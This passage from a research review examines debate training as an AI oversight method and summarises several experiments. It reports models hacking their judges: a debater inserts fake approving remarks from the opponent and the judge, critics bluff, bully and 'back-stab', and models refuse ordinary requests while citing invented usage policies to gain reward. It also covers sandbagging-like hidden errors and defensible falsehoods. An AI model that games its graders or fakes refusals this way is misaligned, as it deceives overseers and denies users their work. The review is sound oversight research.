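The critique clearly helped in the first four rows, but in the last four it made little difference or slightly lowered the score. The maths rows also show why the choice of baseline matters. With gpt-oss, a judge who read a critique did better than one who read the solver's defence of its own work, but no better than one who read the solution alone. In that case, debate seems to have avoided the harm of one-sided persuasion without otherwise helping the judge.

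In the original five pairings of code and logic, critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. A judge can instead take a critique as testimony and just report that one party says the code works and the other says it doesn't. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of them without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. The judges in the successful pairings did so in 91–100% of them with a critic. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show which one matters more.

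The later results make the successful judges look less independent. For three pairings, Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts when the critic was right with verdicts when it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge, which had appeared to check nearly everything, had a recall (a measure of how often it reached the right verdict) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that defeat the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, so a judge can apparently write out a check and still adopt whatever conclusion the critic reached.

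If a judge follows the critic, an answer's win probability is roughly the chance that the critic endorses it. This is useful when the critic is more knowledgeable than the judge and gives its honest assessment. In these experiments, critics mostly erred by failing to object and rarely invented problems. In the debate format Google DeepMind trained, Bob, the critic, earns reward only from votes against Alice, so a judge who always followed him would reject true and false answers alike. The judge learns nothing from the fact that Bob objects and has to decide whether the objection holds up.

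A commenter who had worked on earlier debate studies similarly complained that this was "just a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both versions under training. The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 exaggerated the gains. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which rose by about 11 percentage points on the logic puzzles and, with the larger Qwen pair, 7.6 on code and 2.5 on maths.

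### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one is that it merely explored the idea. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will lean towards the false statement.

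Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers assigned them, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Human participants chose a statement before and after reading. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across all conditions, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The rise after debate somewhat overstates the benefit, because the debate group started below chance. A debate that only made participants doubt their first impression and guess would have raised their accuracy to 50%.

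Training could get more accurate verdicts from such judges by taking their confidence into account. In the pooled data from people who read debates, 61.3% of final answers were right, but the figure was 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Carro and colleagues also combined participants into groups and weighted their votes by confidence, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

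Weaker AI models did worse. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers then told the model judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, even though a stronger model was arguing for the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a little easier to correct, with its accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it for a good enough reason. These instructions somewhat conflict, so some judges may have been obeying the first one rather than failing to follow the argument.

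More judges didn't help when they were all the same model. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three. When three copies discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in holding the right belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, judges who were alone in being right changed their answer less often than judges who were alone in being wrong.

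Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that a judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This fits the older experiments, where debate did best if the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on tasks without that advantage, where it often did little better than letting the judge answer directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that judges with higher general ability did better in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

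The studies so far all assigned the sides or used untrained critics, so they show how judges respond to a given answer, not which answer a debater would choose if free to do so. But a first debater who could learn the judge's beliefs could win easily. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard the reward for persuading the judge as a fundamental tension in debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*.

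### Rewarding a justified "I don't know"

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take more turns than the debate allows. If the judge must still pick a winner, training rewards whichever definite answer survives. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge also reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. Bob would defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

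They illustrate the idea with a game in which one player tries to finish on a high number and the other on a low one. The debate is about whether perfect play ends on 4 or less, and it allows only two moves, one by each player.

In the first case, the low player can answer any opening move by ending the game on a 4 or a 2. Other replies would lead to a third move, but two moves are enough to prove that the answer is yes. A debater who claimed that the game was too long to settle would therefore lose.

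In the second case, the high player can open with a move that lets the low player either end the game on 10 or pass the turn back to the high player, who would then finish on 5. Perfect play ends on 5, so the true answer is no. But a two-move debate stops when the turn passes back, before the game reaches a number. The low player can avoid this only by ending on 10, which is worse for the low player. So a debater who says that two moves can't settle the question rightly wins.

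The same test works for a game of Go when the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says the result depends on play beyond move 100, then delays as long as she can. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown she was wrong.

All this depends on Bob playing well. The claim that a question can't be settled is false whenever a short proof exists, but it goes unrefuted if Bob misses the proof. Suppose he finds it 30% of the time and the judge always accepts it. Falsely claiming that the question can't be settled then wins 70% of debates. In the earlier example, an honest attempt at a hard question won about 62%, so the model would do better to stop trying. The false answer with the well-hidden flaw won 86%, so the model would still prefer that. Rewarding admissions of ignorance makes Alice hold back when she expects to lose the argument, which can differ from when she expects to be wrong.

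Irving and colleagues point out that developers could detect only some of these failures. Developers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that the debates became useless, but they might miss a confident answer she should have withheld if Bob couldn't show that giving it was a mistake.

Another check is to ask the judge for an opinion after every statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question, and whoever spoke last probably won. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* raises the possibility that on some questions, the best play by both sides could end in a stalemate because the arguments become too complex for the judge to understand.

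### Questions about values

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a debate game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two players see the photograph, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob can say that it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would continue above and below the spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which either of them can reveal. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult once the players understood the rules.

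Checking a fact can't settle a dispute about whether to break a promise to help a friend. The debaters may agree on every fact and still disagree about which duty matters more, and what would make either of them right is itself disputed. Each answer still has a well-defined probability of winning, so training has a target whether or not there is a true answer. In the 2025 experiments on moral dilemmas, the judge usually took the same side of a question whichever models were arguing. On such questions, defensible answers may mostly be those that agree with the judge's values.

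Irving and colleagues admitted that someone could believe that debate works for questions about cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggested measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are known to be biased.

One hope is that a model trained to argue well about moral questions will also judge them well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this at Google DeepMind in a setup where arguments competed but no opponent replied. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that each involved two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair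 in both orders, and training reinforced the arguments it preferred.

The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When human raters strongly preferred one of two arguments, the model chose the same one 93% of the time, excluding pairs on which it reached no clear verdict. Training made the model's own arguments more forceful, and it used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "though" less often.

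The researchers then tested the trained model on other moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

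The model became more decisive and more consistent, but not more accurate. It got slightly worse at fables, which are the closest thing here to questions with right answers. Four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the effect of swapping the options more than training did, to 2.1%.

These results come from one small model that judged itself, and an opponent might have challenged some of the empty confidence. The third row covers quarrels in which the model sides with whichever person gives the account. An ordinary debate would have more trouble fixing this, because each verdict may be easy to defend given the story as told. Bob would have to put the other side's version to a fresh copy of Alice to expose the contradiction, much as cross-examination did in the debates between people.

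## What first debaters have learned in training experiments

An experiment can show whether debate training favours true answers only if the first debater chooses its own answer. Early training experiments assigned the sides instead. Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and those Radhakrishnan trained at Anthropic in 2023, had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Training therefore could not change how often these models defended wrong answers, however well they learned to argue.

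### Mathematics with and without an opponent

The most detailed experiment with a free choice of answer was run at Google DeepMind. Alice solves mathematics problems, Bob criticises her solutions, and a weaker, frozen judge votes on her final answers. Kenton and colleagues also trained the model with the same judge but no opponent, and separately with a program that checked its final answers against an answer key. Training with the answer key gives a rough ceiling on what training with a judge could achieve. They trained on half the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

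| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge who has read Bob's critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Adding an opponent closed about 45% of the gap between the unopposed model and the one trained on correct answers. The model started slightly below 67%, so training on the judge's votes alone raised it by at least six points, and adding an opponent raised it by two more.

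The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when they mostly succeed or fail together depending on how hard the problem is. The averages also combine different kinds of run. The three unopposed runs differed only in their random seeds, while the four debate runs included three with different word limits for Bob and one with a different prompt. The answer key had a single run. The researchers also used the same validation results to find and measure each run's peak, which tends to make every peak look a little too high.

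Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. A developer without an answer key can't see where the peak is, so a method that has to be stopped there is of little use. The unopposed model's accuracy fell as training continued, even though its reward kept rising. With an opponent, accuracy levelled off and stayed close to its peak.

### How well the judge's votes tracked the truth

To measure reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It equals 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. The formula is

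MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects.

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 70 of them and 5 of the 25 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. A judge who accepts all 75 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.40. The second judge is still right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the first, so accuracy would make the decline look much milder.

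The MCC fell steadily during training without an opponent but remained stable for much longer with one. Its numerator is positive exactly when the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, so the MCC is closely related to J, the difference in reward rates that determines whether wrong answers become rarer.

However, the MCC pools all the problems, while training compares answers to the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts most answers to easy problems and rejects most answers to hard ones. It could have a fairly high MCC even if it slightly preferred wrong answers on every problem that Alice gets right only some of the time. She has the most to learn from those problems.

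### What the remaining shortfall means

Debate finished 2.6 points below training on correct answers. Some of this gap could come from defensible errors, which are wrong answers that training reinforced because they survived Bob's critiques. Slower learning could also contribute, since Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice and Bob also share weights, so learning one role may interfere with the other.

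Simple slow learning can't fully explain the gap, because accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training run. More of the same training would probably not have closed the gap, and the researchers don't know why accuracy stopped rising. A useful test would be to train Alice on the answer key with debate's lower learning rate and half-sized share of the batch. If she still reached 77%, defensible errors would become the more likely explanation.

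The 2.6-point difference in accuracy doesn't measure how many of Alice's wrong answers are defensible, either. Even the model trained on correct answers got about 23% of the problems wrong, probably mostly because it couldn't solve them, and the model trained with debate got about 25% wrong. Accuracy alone can't separate the errors that would win a debate from those that would lose.

The researchers also checked whether the two players were still improving. This is hard to tell from self-play, where the win rate can stay steady while both improve. So they matched Alice and Bob against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice seemed to improve for about the first 40% of the run and Bob for about the first 25%. They saw no clear sign of the feared cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. But the versions they compared were only 5% of the run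 apart, so the test could miss a slow cycle, and it couldn't detect a blind spot that every version shared.

### What the unopposed model learned

In runs without Bob, Alice learned to add fake remarks from Bob or the judge approving her own solution. Kenton and colleagues found this kind of impersonation in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge became less careful over the same period. Its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often just repeated her steps.

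In one transcript, a boss delivers nine numbered letters during the day, putting each new one on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

Alice assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Each of the first seven letters may or may not still be on the pile, so she answers 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the remaining letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704.

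After reaching an answer of 128, Alice wrote an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge praises her logic, and she added "Easy win." The real judge accepted the answer. Its summary of her argument had the secretary typing letter 9 last, whereas Alice had it typed first, and the judge didn't notice the difference. A real opponent could have refuted her in one sentence by pointing out that letter 9 might already be finished.

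Two other attempts to protect the judge without an opponent made things worse. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. Seeing a correct solution was supposed to make a wrong one less convincing, but Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, she had to write short numbered steps that were easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format made the mathematics harder to do.

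### What the opponent changed

Late in debate training, Alice showed none of this impersonation. She still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, so having an opponent stopped the crudest tricks but did not make her solutions careful. The judge kept working through the mathematics step by step.

Bob conceded often at first and rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried a second prompt that told him to present the strongest case against Alice, and he ended up behaving the same way as under the "Honest Broker" prompt. Many of his objections were sound and pointed to steps Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, but others were bluffs. In one transcript, Alice correctly finds the two values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence and checks both, as well as the special case in which the first term is zero. Bob declares "Alice is wrong" and claims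 that her treatment of the special case contradicts her method. The judge redoes the algebra and sides with Alice.

The judge could resist such bluffs partly because Bob had to be brief. According to the blog post by Kenton and colleagues, Bob won almost every debate in the early runs without a word limit, and Alice's accuracy collapsed during training. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

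The blog post also describes Bob using bold type and capital letters, and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The researchers consider judge hacking the likely default in debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that under a word limit, a flaw that takes 300 words to explain may go unpunished. The limit lowers *sT*, the chance that a spurious critique defeats a true answer, but it can also lower *u*, the chance that the judge accepts a real flaw.

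In this experiment, a right answer can hide faulty reasoning. The judge's ruling and the accuracy score both depend only on the final answer, so if two of Alice's mistakes cancel out, she still earns full reward and is scored as correct. When Bob exposes a real gap in her reasoning, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Part of debate's appeal was that a judge could check one small step instead of redoing the whole task, and judging only the final answer gives up some of that advantage. Training on the answer key also rewards only the final answer, so the 77.3% also includes an unknown number of right answers with faulty reasoning.

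### A weaker judge

To see whether debate helps more when the judge is weaker, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly have solved the problems by itself. Without an opponent, Alice hacked this judge very quickly, with lines such as "The judge is convinced". Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on Alice's accuracy.

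When the weakened judge saw both a critique and a rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge made more mistakes from the start, but its verdicts got worse at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's. The researchers suggest this rate may matter more for sustaining accuracy than the judge's quality at any one time. That fits the rule that only differences in win probability matter, since a judge who is often wrong can still prefer true answers on average.

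The debates were unpleasant to read. Bob mostly bluffed, and Alice replied with accusations and capital letters. Early tests with the ordinary judge found no benefit from the rebuttal, probably because a single critique had already kept the judge's verdicts steady.

### A first debater told to be wrong

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to hide a subtle error in her solution and make sure that her final answer was wrong. Her accuracy started very low, but she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her accuracy eventually reached about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. If false answers had been easier to defend than true ones, training should have made her better at following the instruction.

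This also happened without an opponent, so an opponent wasn't needed to discourage deliberate errors. With the weakened judge and no opponent, Alice learned to disregard the instruction over roughly the first 20% of training, then began to hack the judge. The judge's verdicts remained more reliable when there was an opponent.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment tests only a mild form of dishonesty, as the researchers say. Alice's early lies were clumsy. She sometimes revealed her instructions in the solution, and in one transcript she showed that her method produced no answer for any case she had tried, but still gave 1,024 as her answer. Such lies are easy to catch, so training soon eliminates them. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model that could already identify which falsehoods were hardest to refute, or one that had acquired a dishonest goal through training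 instead of a prompt.

In one version with the weakened judge, Bob also had instructions to mislead. He invented arithmetic errors that fooled the judge, and its verdicts got worse. Alice's peak accuracy was still about the same as with ordinary prompts.

### Rising accuracy and a judge who rejects right answers

A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, found the same pattern without instructing either debater to mislead. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In the longer of two debate formats, the first debater proposed a solution, the opponent criticised it, the first debater replied, and the opponent gave the final reply. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with no opponent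 and another on correct answers.

The first debater's accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, debaters trained in either debate format ended with accuracy between that of the unopposed model and that of the model trained on correct answers. When a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, because that judge could classify nearly all the solutions correctly from the start.

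Meanwhile, after about 50 training steps of the longer debate, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The opponent had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, usually by calling the proof incomplete. It had also learned what the researchers called a "back-stab", in which it agreed in its first critique that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its final statement, when the first debater could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

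The first debater could still learn from these verdicts because only differences in win probability matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct solutions win 90% of the time and wrong ones 40% before the opponent learns to bully the judge, and that these rates then fall to 40% and 10%. Most correct solutions now lose, but they still win more often than wrong ones, by 30 percentage points instead of 50, so training still pushes the debater towards correct solutions, though less strongly.

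This explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't prove it. Accuracy also rose without an opponent, and some of the gain may have had little to do with debate. The researchers had limited each turn to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, and a model can become more accurate under such a limit by learning to finish in time. Kenton and colleagues think the researchers set the limit because the problems were too easy for Qwen. If so, much of the training may have recovered ability the model already had.

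The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions, because they ran each method only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the unopposed model. They think the hacking happens because the opponent is always rewarded for arguing that the solution is wrong, and because it speaks last. They suggest penalising the opponent when the first debater can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

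Bob also spoke last in the standard DeepMind format, but the judge's verdicts stayed fairly stable there. DeepMind's judge was stronger, its problems were harder, and Bob was limited to 150 words. Any of these might explain the difference, and neither team tested them separately across the two setups. DeepMind's early runs suggest that the word limit was important. They also show that accuracy can fall when a debater hacks the judge.

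### Selecting the best of up to 20 answers

Arcadia Alignment studied the same incentives without updating any weights. For each question, the researchers took the 50 solutions they had sampled from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and calculated which one would win if they drew *n* at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one the judge preferred. If the solutions are ranked from 1 for the worst to 50 for the best, the probability of selecting the one with rank *r* is

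(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the draws ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. When *n* is 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. When *n* is 20, the top solution has a 33% chance, and the chosen solution is in the top ten 99% of the time. Raising *n* simulates stronger training of the first debater. The same formula with the ranking reversed simulates a stronger opponent, who picks the most damaging critique.

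The experiments used 28 questions that the model usually got wrong, drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and Lean proofs. Without an opponent, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding one critique made selection raise accuracy on the programming problems and reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs.

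A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. On the first two tasks, a debate helped more than giving the first debater the same number of extra tokens to think with, so more text alone doesn't explain the gains. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better.

Making the opponent stronger had no detectable effect on average. The selected solutions were about equally accurate whether the critique was a random one or the most damaging of ten. But on five of the ten programming problems, a stronger opponent helped, because it was more likely to calculate a specific case in which the program failed.

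On another problem, even the strongest opponent couldn't find an example that made the program fail. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two types of machine for a factory. It used a search that works only if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises steadily, but here the cost jumps up and down. The opponent identified this weakness and tried two sets of numbers, but the program handled both. The opponent ended by saying that the program could fail on a larger case.

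A small counterexample exists. Suppose one machine processes 10 items and costs 11, another processes 1 item and costs 1, and the factory must process 15 items. Fifteen of the small machines cost 15, but the search discards that option early and returns 16. The wrong program was more defensible than it should have been because its opponent had found the flaw but not a counterexample that would have convinced the judge.

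The debaters had no private reasoning, which made the opponent look worse than it otherwise might have. It had to search for counterexamples in front of the judge, who would have reason to distrust a third objection after watching two fail. The method also can't show whether a model would carry a trick from one question to another, because it selects afresh for each question. Arcadia Alignment considers success in such tests necessary for debate training to work, but not enough to show that it will.

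### Whether the opponent has to learn

It is unclear how much adversarial training contributes. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, training against a frozen critic worked no better than training without an opponent, and sometimes worse. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the first debater.

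The two findings may be compatible. In the sampling experiment, the first debater had no chance to learn which kinds of error the critic misses. In reinforcement learning, Alice faces the same critic on thousands of problems and can learn this. She could then exploit a frozen critic like any other fixed grader, while a critic that is also learning could adapt. The sampling experiment also applied much less optimization pressure than a full training run, and its estimates became noisier as the opponent grew stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit.

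In a follow-up analysis of the sampling data, using the average verdict over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while picking out the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. If that carries over to training, it might be better to put some of the effort of making Bob stronger into collecting several independent critiques of each answer. Those critiques would still need to come from a critic that Alice hadn't learned to evade.

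### An unopposed model that fooled stronger judges

Every debate experiment so far has used tasks with answers that a program can check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen on open-ended requests, though it involved no debate. The researchers trained small language models to get high scores from a judge model on ordinary user requests. Their standard of quality was a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately.

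When the judge didn't reason, the usual reward hacking followed. The trained model's scores from its own judge kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Models trained against reasoning judges scored very highly with both, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy invented to fit it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

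The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a Llama model with eight billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much more capable models. Liu and colleagues had even added a rule to gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against responses designed to manipulate the score, after seeing such responses in early tests.

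The study also shows that testing a judge on existing answers can reveal little about the answers a model will learn to give it in training. After the smaller judges were trained, the reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than the non-reasoning judges did on a fixed set of responses. But the models trained with the two kinds of judge turned out completely different.

An opponent might well have stopped this trick just by pointing out that the policy didn't exist and that the user had asked for a story, though nobody has tested this. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be harder on subjective tasks, where a judge may struggle to distinguish sound reasoning from a plausible or flattering argument. It would also be harder to know whether debate was working. They suggest that a stronger judge, kept out of training, could stand in for the answer key on such tasks, but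 the Llama model that refused to write stories scored very highly by that measure.

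## Using the answer when no opponent is present

A person who asks a debate-trained model a question normally gets the first debater's opening turn and nothing else. The user goes without:

- the attack, which might have pointed to a wrong step;
- the verdict, which might have gone against the answer;
- the transcript, from which the user could have formed their own view;
- any sign of how contested the answer was, since a solution that would win all eight of the judge's votes looks the same as one that would win five.

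In a transcript from Kenton and colleagues, Alice gives a mistaken answer of about 15.86 for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. Without Bob's critique, a user would see a page of competent algebra and a figure that is off by less than 1%.

The gap between defensible and true answers matters more when no opponent is there to object, but it still matters when one is, because an opponent would catch only some of the false answers.

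### Exposable and defensible errors

A false answer is an exposable error if the training opponent would defeat it in front of the judge, and a defensible error if it would survive. This two-way split is a temporary simplification, since the real probability of winning can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are false, and an opponent would expose 100 of those in a debate. If someone uses the answers without a debate, 15% of them are false. If they run a debate first and the judge rejects no true answers, they keep 900 answers, of which 50, or 5.6%, are false.

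Now suppose that further training removes all 100 exposable errors. The effect depends on what the model says instead.

| State of training | True | Exposable errors | Defensible errors | False if used directly | False after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 850 | 100 | 50 | 15% | 5.6% |
| Complete; the 100 became true | 950 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Complete; half became true, half defensible errors | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
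| Complete; the 100 became defensible errors | 850 | 0 | 150 | 15% | 15% |

Once training is complete, a debate with the same opponent exposes no more false answers, so the user loses nothing by skipping it. The judge also accepts all 1,000 answers whether training left 5% or 15% of them false, so a developer can't tell which from the verdicts.

Without an opponent, errors that an opponent could have exposed can reach the user, but answers with such errors were never defensible. A defensible answer is false only when it contains an error that an opponent could not expose, and those errors reach the user whether or not an opponent is present.

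Real judges also reject some true answers. If the judge rejects one in five, as in the toy model, a debate still helps while training is incomplete, because 50 of the 730 accepted answers are false (6.8%), compared with 15% of the direct answers. After the best kind of complete training, though, the judge would accept 760 true answers and 50 false ones. It would reject 190 true answers and no false ones, so 6.2% of the accepted answers would be false, compared with 5% of the direct answers.

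### When the missing opponent costs most

In practice, training has not removed all the errors that an opponent could expose. The transcript in which Bob exposes Alice's false minimum comes from 65% of the way through the run, well after her accuracy had levelled off. Kenton and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases were. However, the judge's verdicts still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones after Alice had stopped improving.

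One likely reason is that refuting an answer does not supply a better one. If all of the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, training has no true answer to reinforce. Alice's prompt also told her that every question was solvable and asked for a final answer, which gave her little opportunity to say she couldn't solve it. On problems like these, a debate would still help a user by warning them that the answer may be wrong.

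An opponent would also help when the model faces unfamiliar questions. Irving and colleagues stress that debate is not designed to make models robust to new kinds of input, and they expect developers to need other methods for that. Kenton and colleagues warn that even a fairly small number of training questions on which the judge can be fooled might have outsized effects, because persuasion seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. On a new subject, a model might still give answers that sound well defended but are no longer accurate.

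Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers on a new subject are false. If the opponent exposes two thirds of them, as in the first example, debate cuts the share of false answers among those accepted from 30% to 12.5%. But the opponent is usually the same model and may find the subject just as unfamiliar. If it exposes only one third, 22% of the accepted answers are still false. How much users lose without an opponent depends on whether the model's skill at criticism carries over to new subjects better than its skill at answering.

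A sudden change in a model's behaviour is harder to contain without an opponent. Irving and colleagues note that debate can protect people either because the debaters stay honest throughout or because an honest debater corrects a sudden large defection by the other. A direct answer has only the first protection. A separate risk is that a model could behave differently when it knows nobody is checking, even on questions it answered correctly in training.

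The errors that remain after successful training are the hardest to refute, and most users have less time and skill than the opponent that missed them. For example, a company that used the faulty factory program from Arcadia Alignment's experiment might slightly overpay for its machines, and nothing would crash or look odd.

Users do have some advantages. They may know local facts that neither debater had, or see an answer fail when they act on it. A transcript can also help when the verdict is wrong. An engineer who read the debate about the factory program would have seen the opponent's unproven objection to its search method and known what to test. But if nobody found the flaw during the debate, the transcript contains nothing for the user to follow up.

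### What can be done at deployment

Defenders of the direct answer can cite the strong attacks used in training, which reduce errors that an opponent could expose on similar questions. But defensible errors remain because they earn at least as much reward as true answers.

The model can also simulate debates before it answers. Irving and colleagues think strong models might learn to argue against themselves internally even without being trained to. A simulated opponent can catch errors that a real opponent could expose, including some that the model would make only because it answered too quickly.

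Simulation can backfire if the model picks whichever answer wins most often. In the toy model, a true answer wins 80% of debates, an average false answer 52% and the falsehood that is hardest to refute 91%. If the model simulates a thousand debates about each, it will almost certainly rank the hardest falsehood first, the truth second and the average falsehood last. Simulating more debates makes the estimated win probabilities more precise, but that helps the model identify the truth only if true answers have the highest win probability.

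Developers can also run full debates on a sample of answers, as Kenton and colleagues propose. This kind of audit shows how common exposable errors are, so it is a good way to detect that a model has got worse on new questions. However, it corrects only the few answers in the sample. If a tenth of the answers in the first example went to debate, the audit would expose about 10 of the 100 exposable errors. Rare errors require large samples. If one answer in a thousand has a particular flaw, developers need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of including a case. An audit can't reveal defensible errors, because the same opponent and judge would miss them in any sample.

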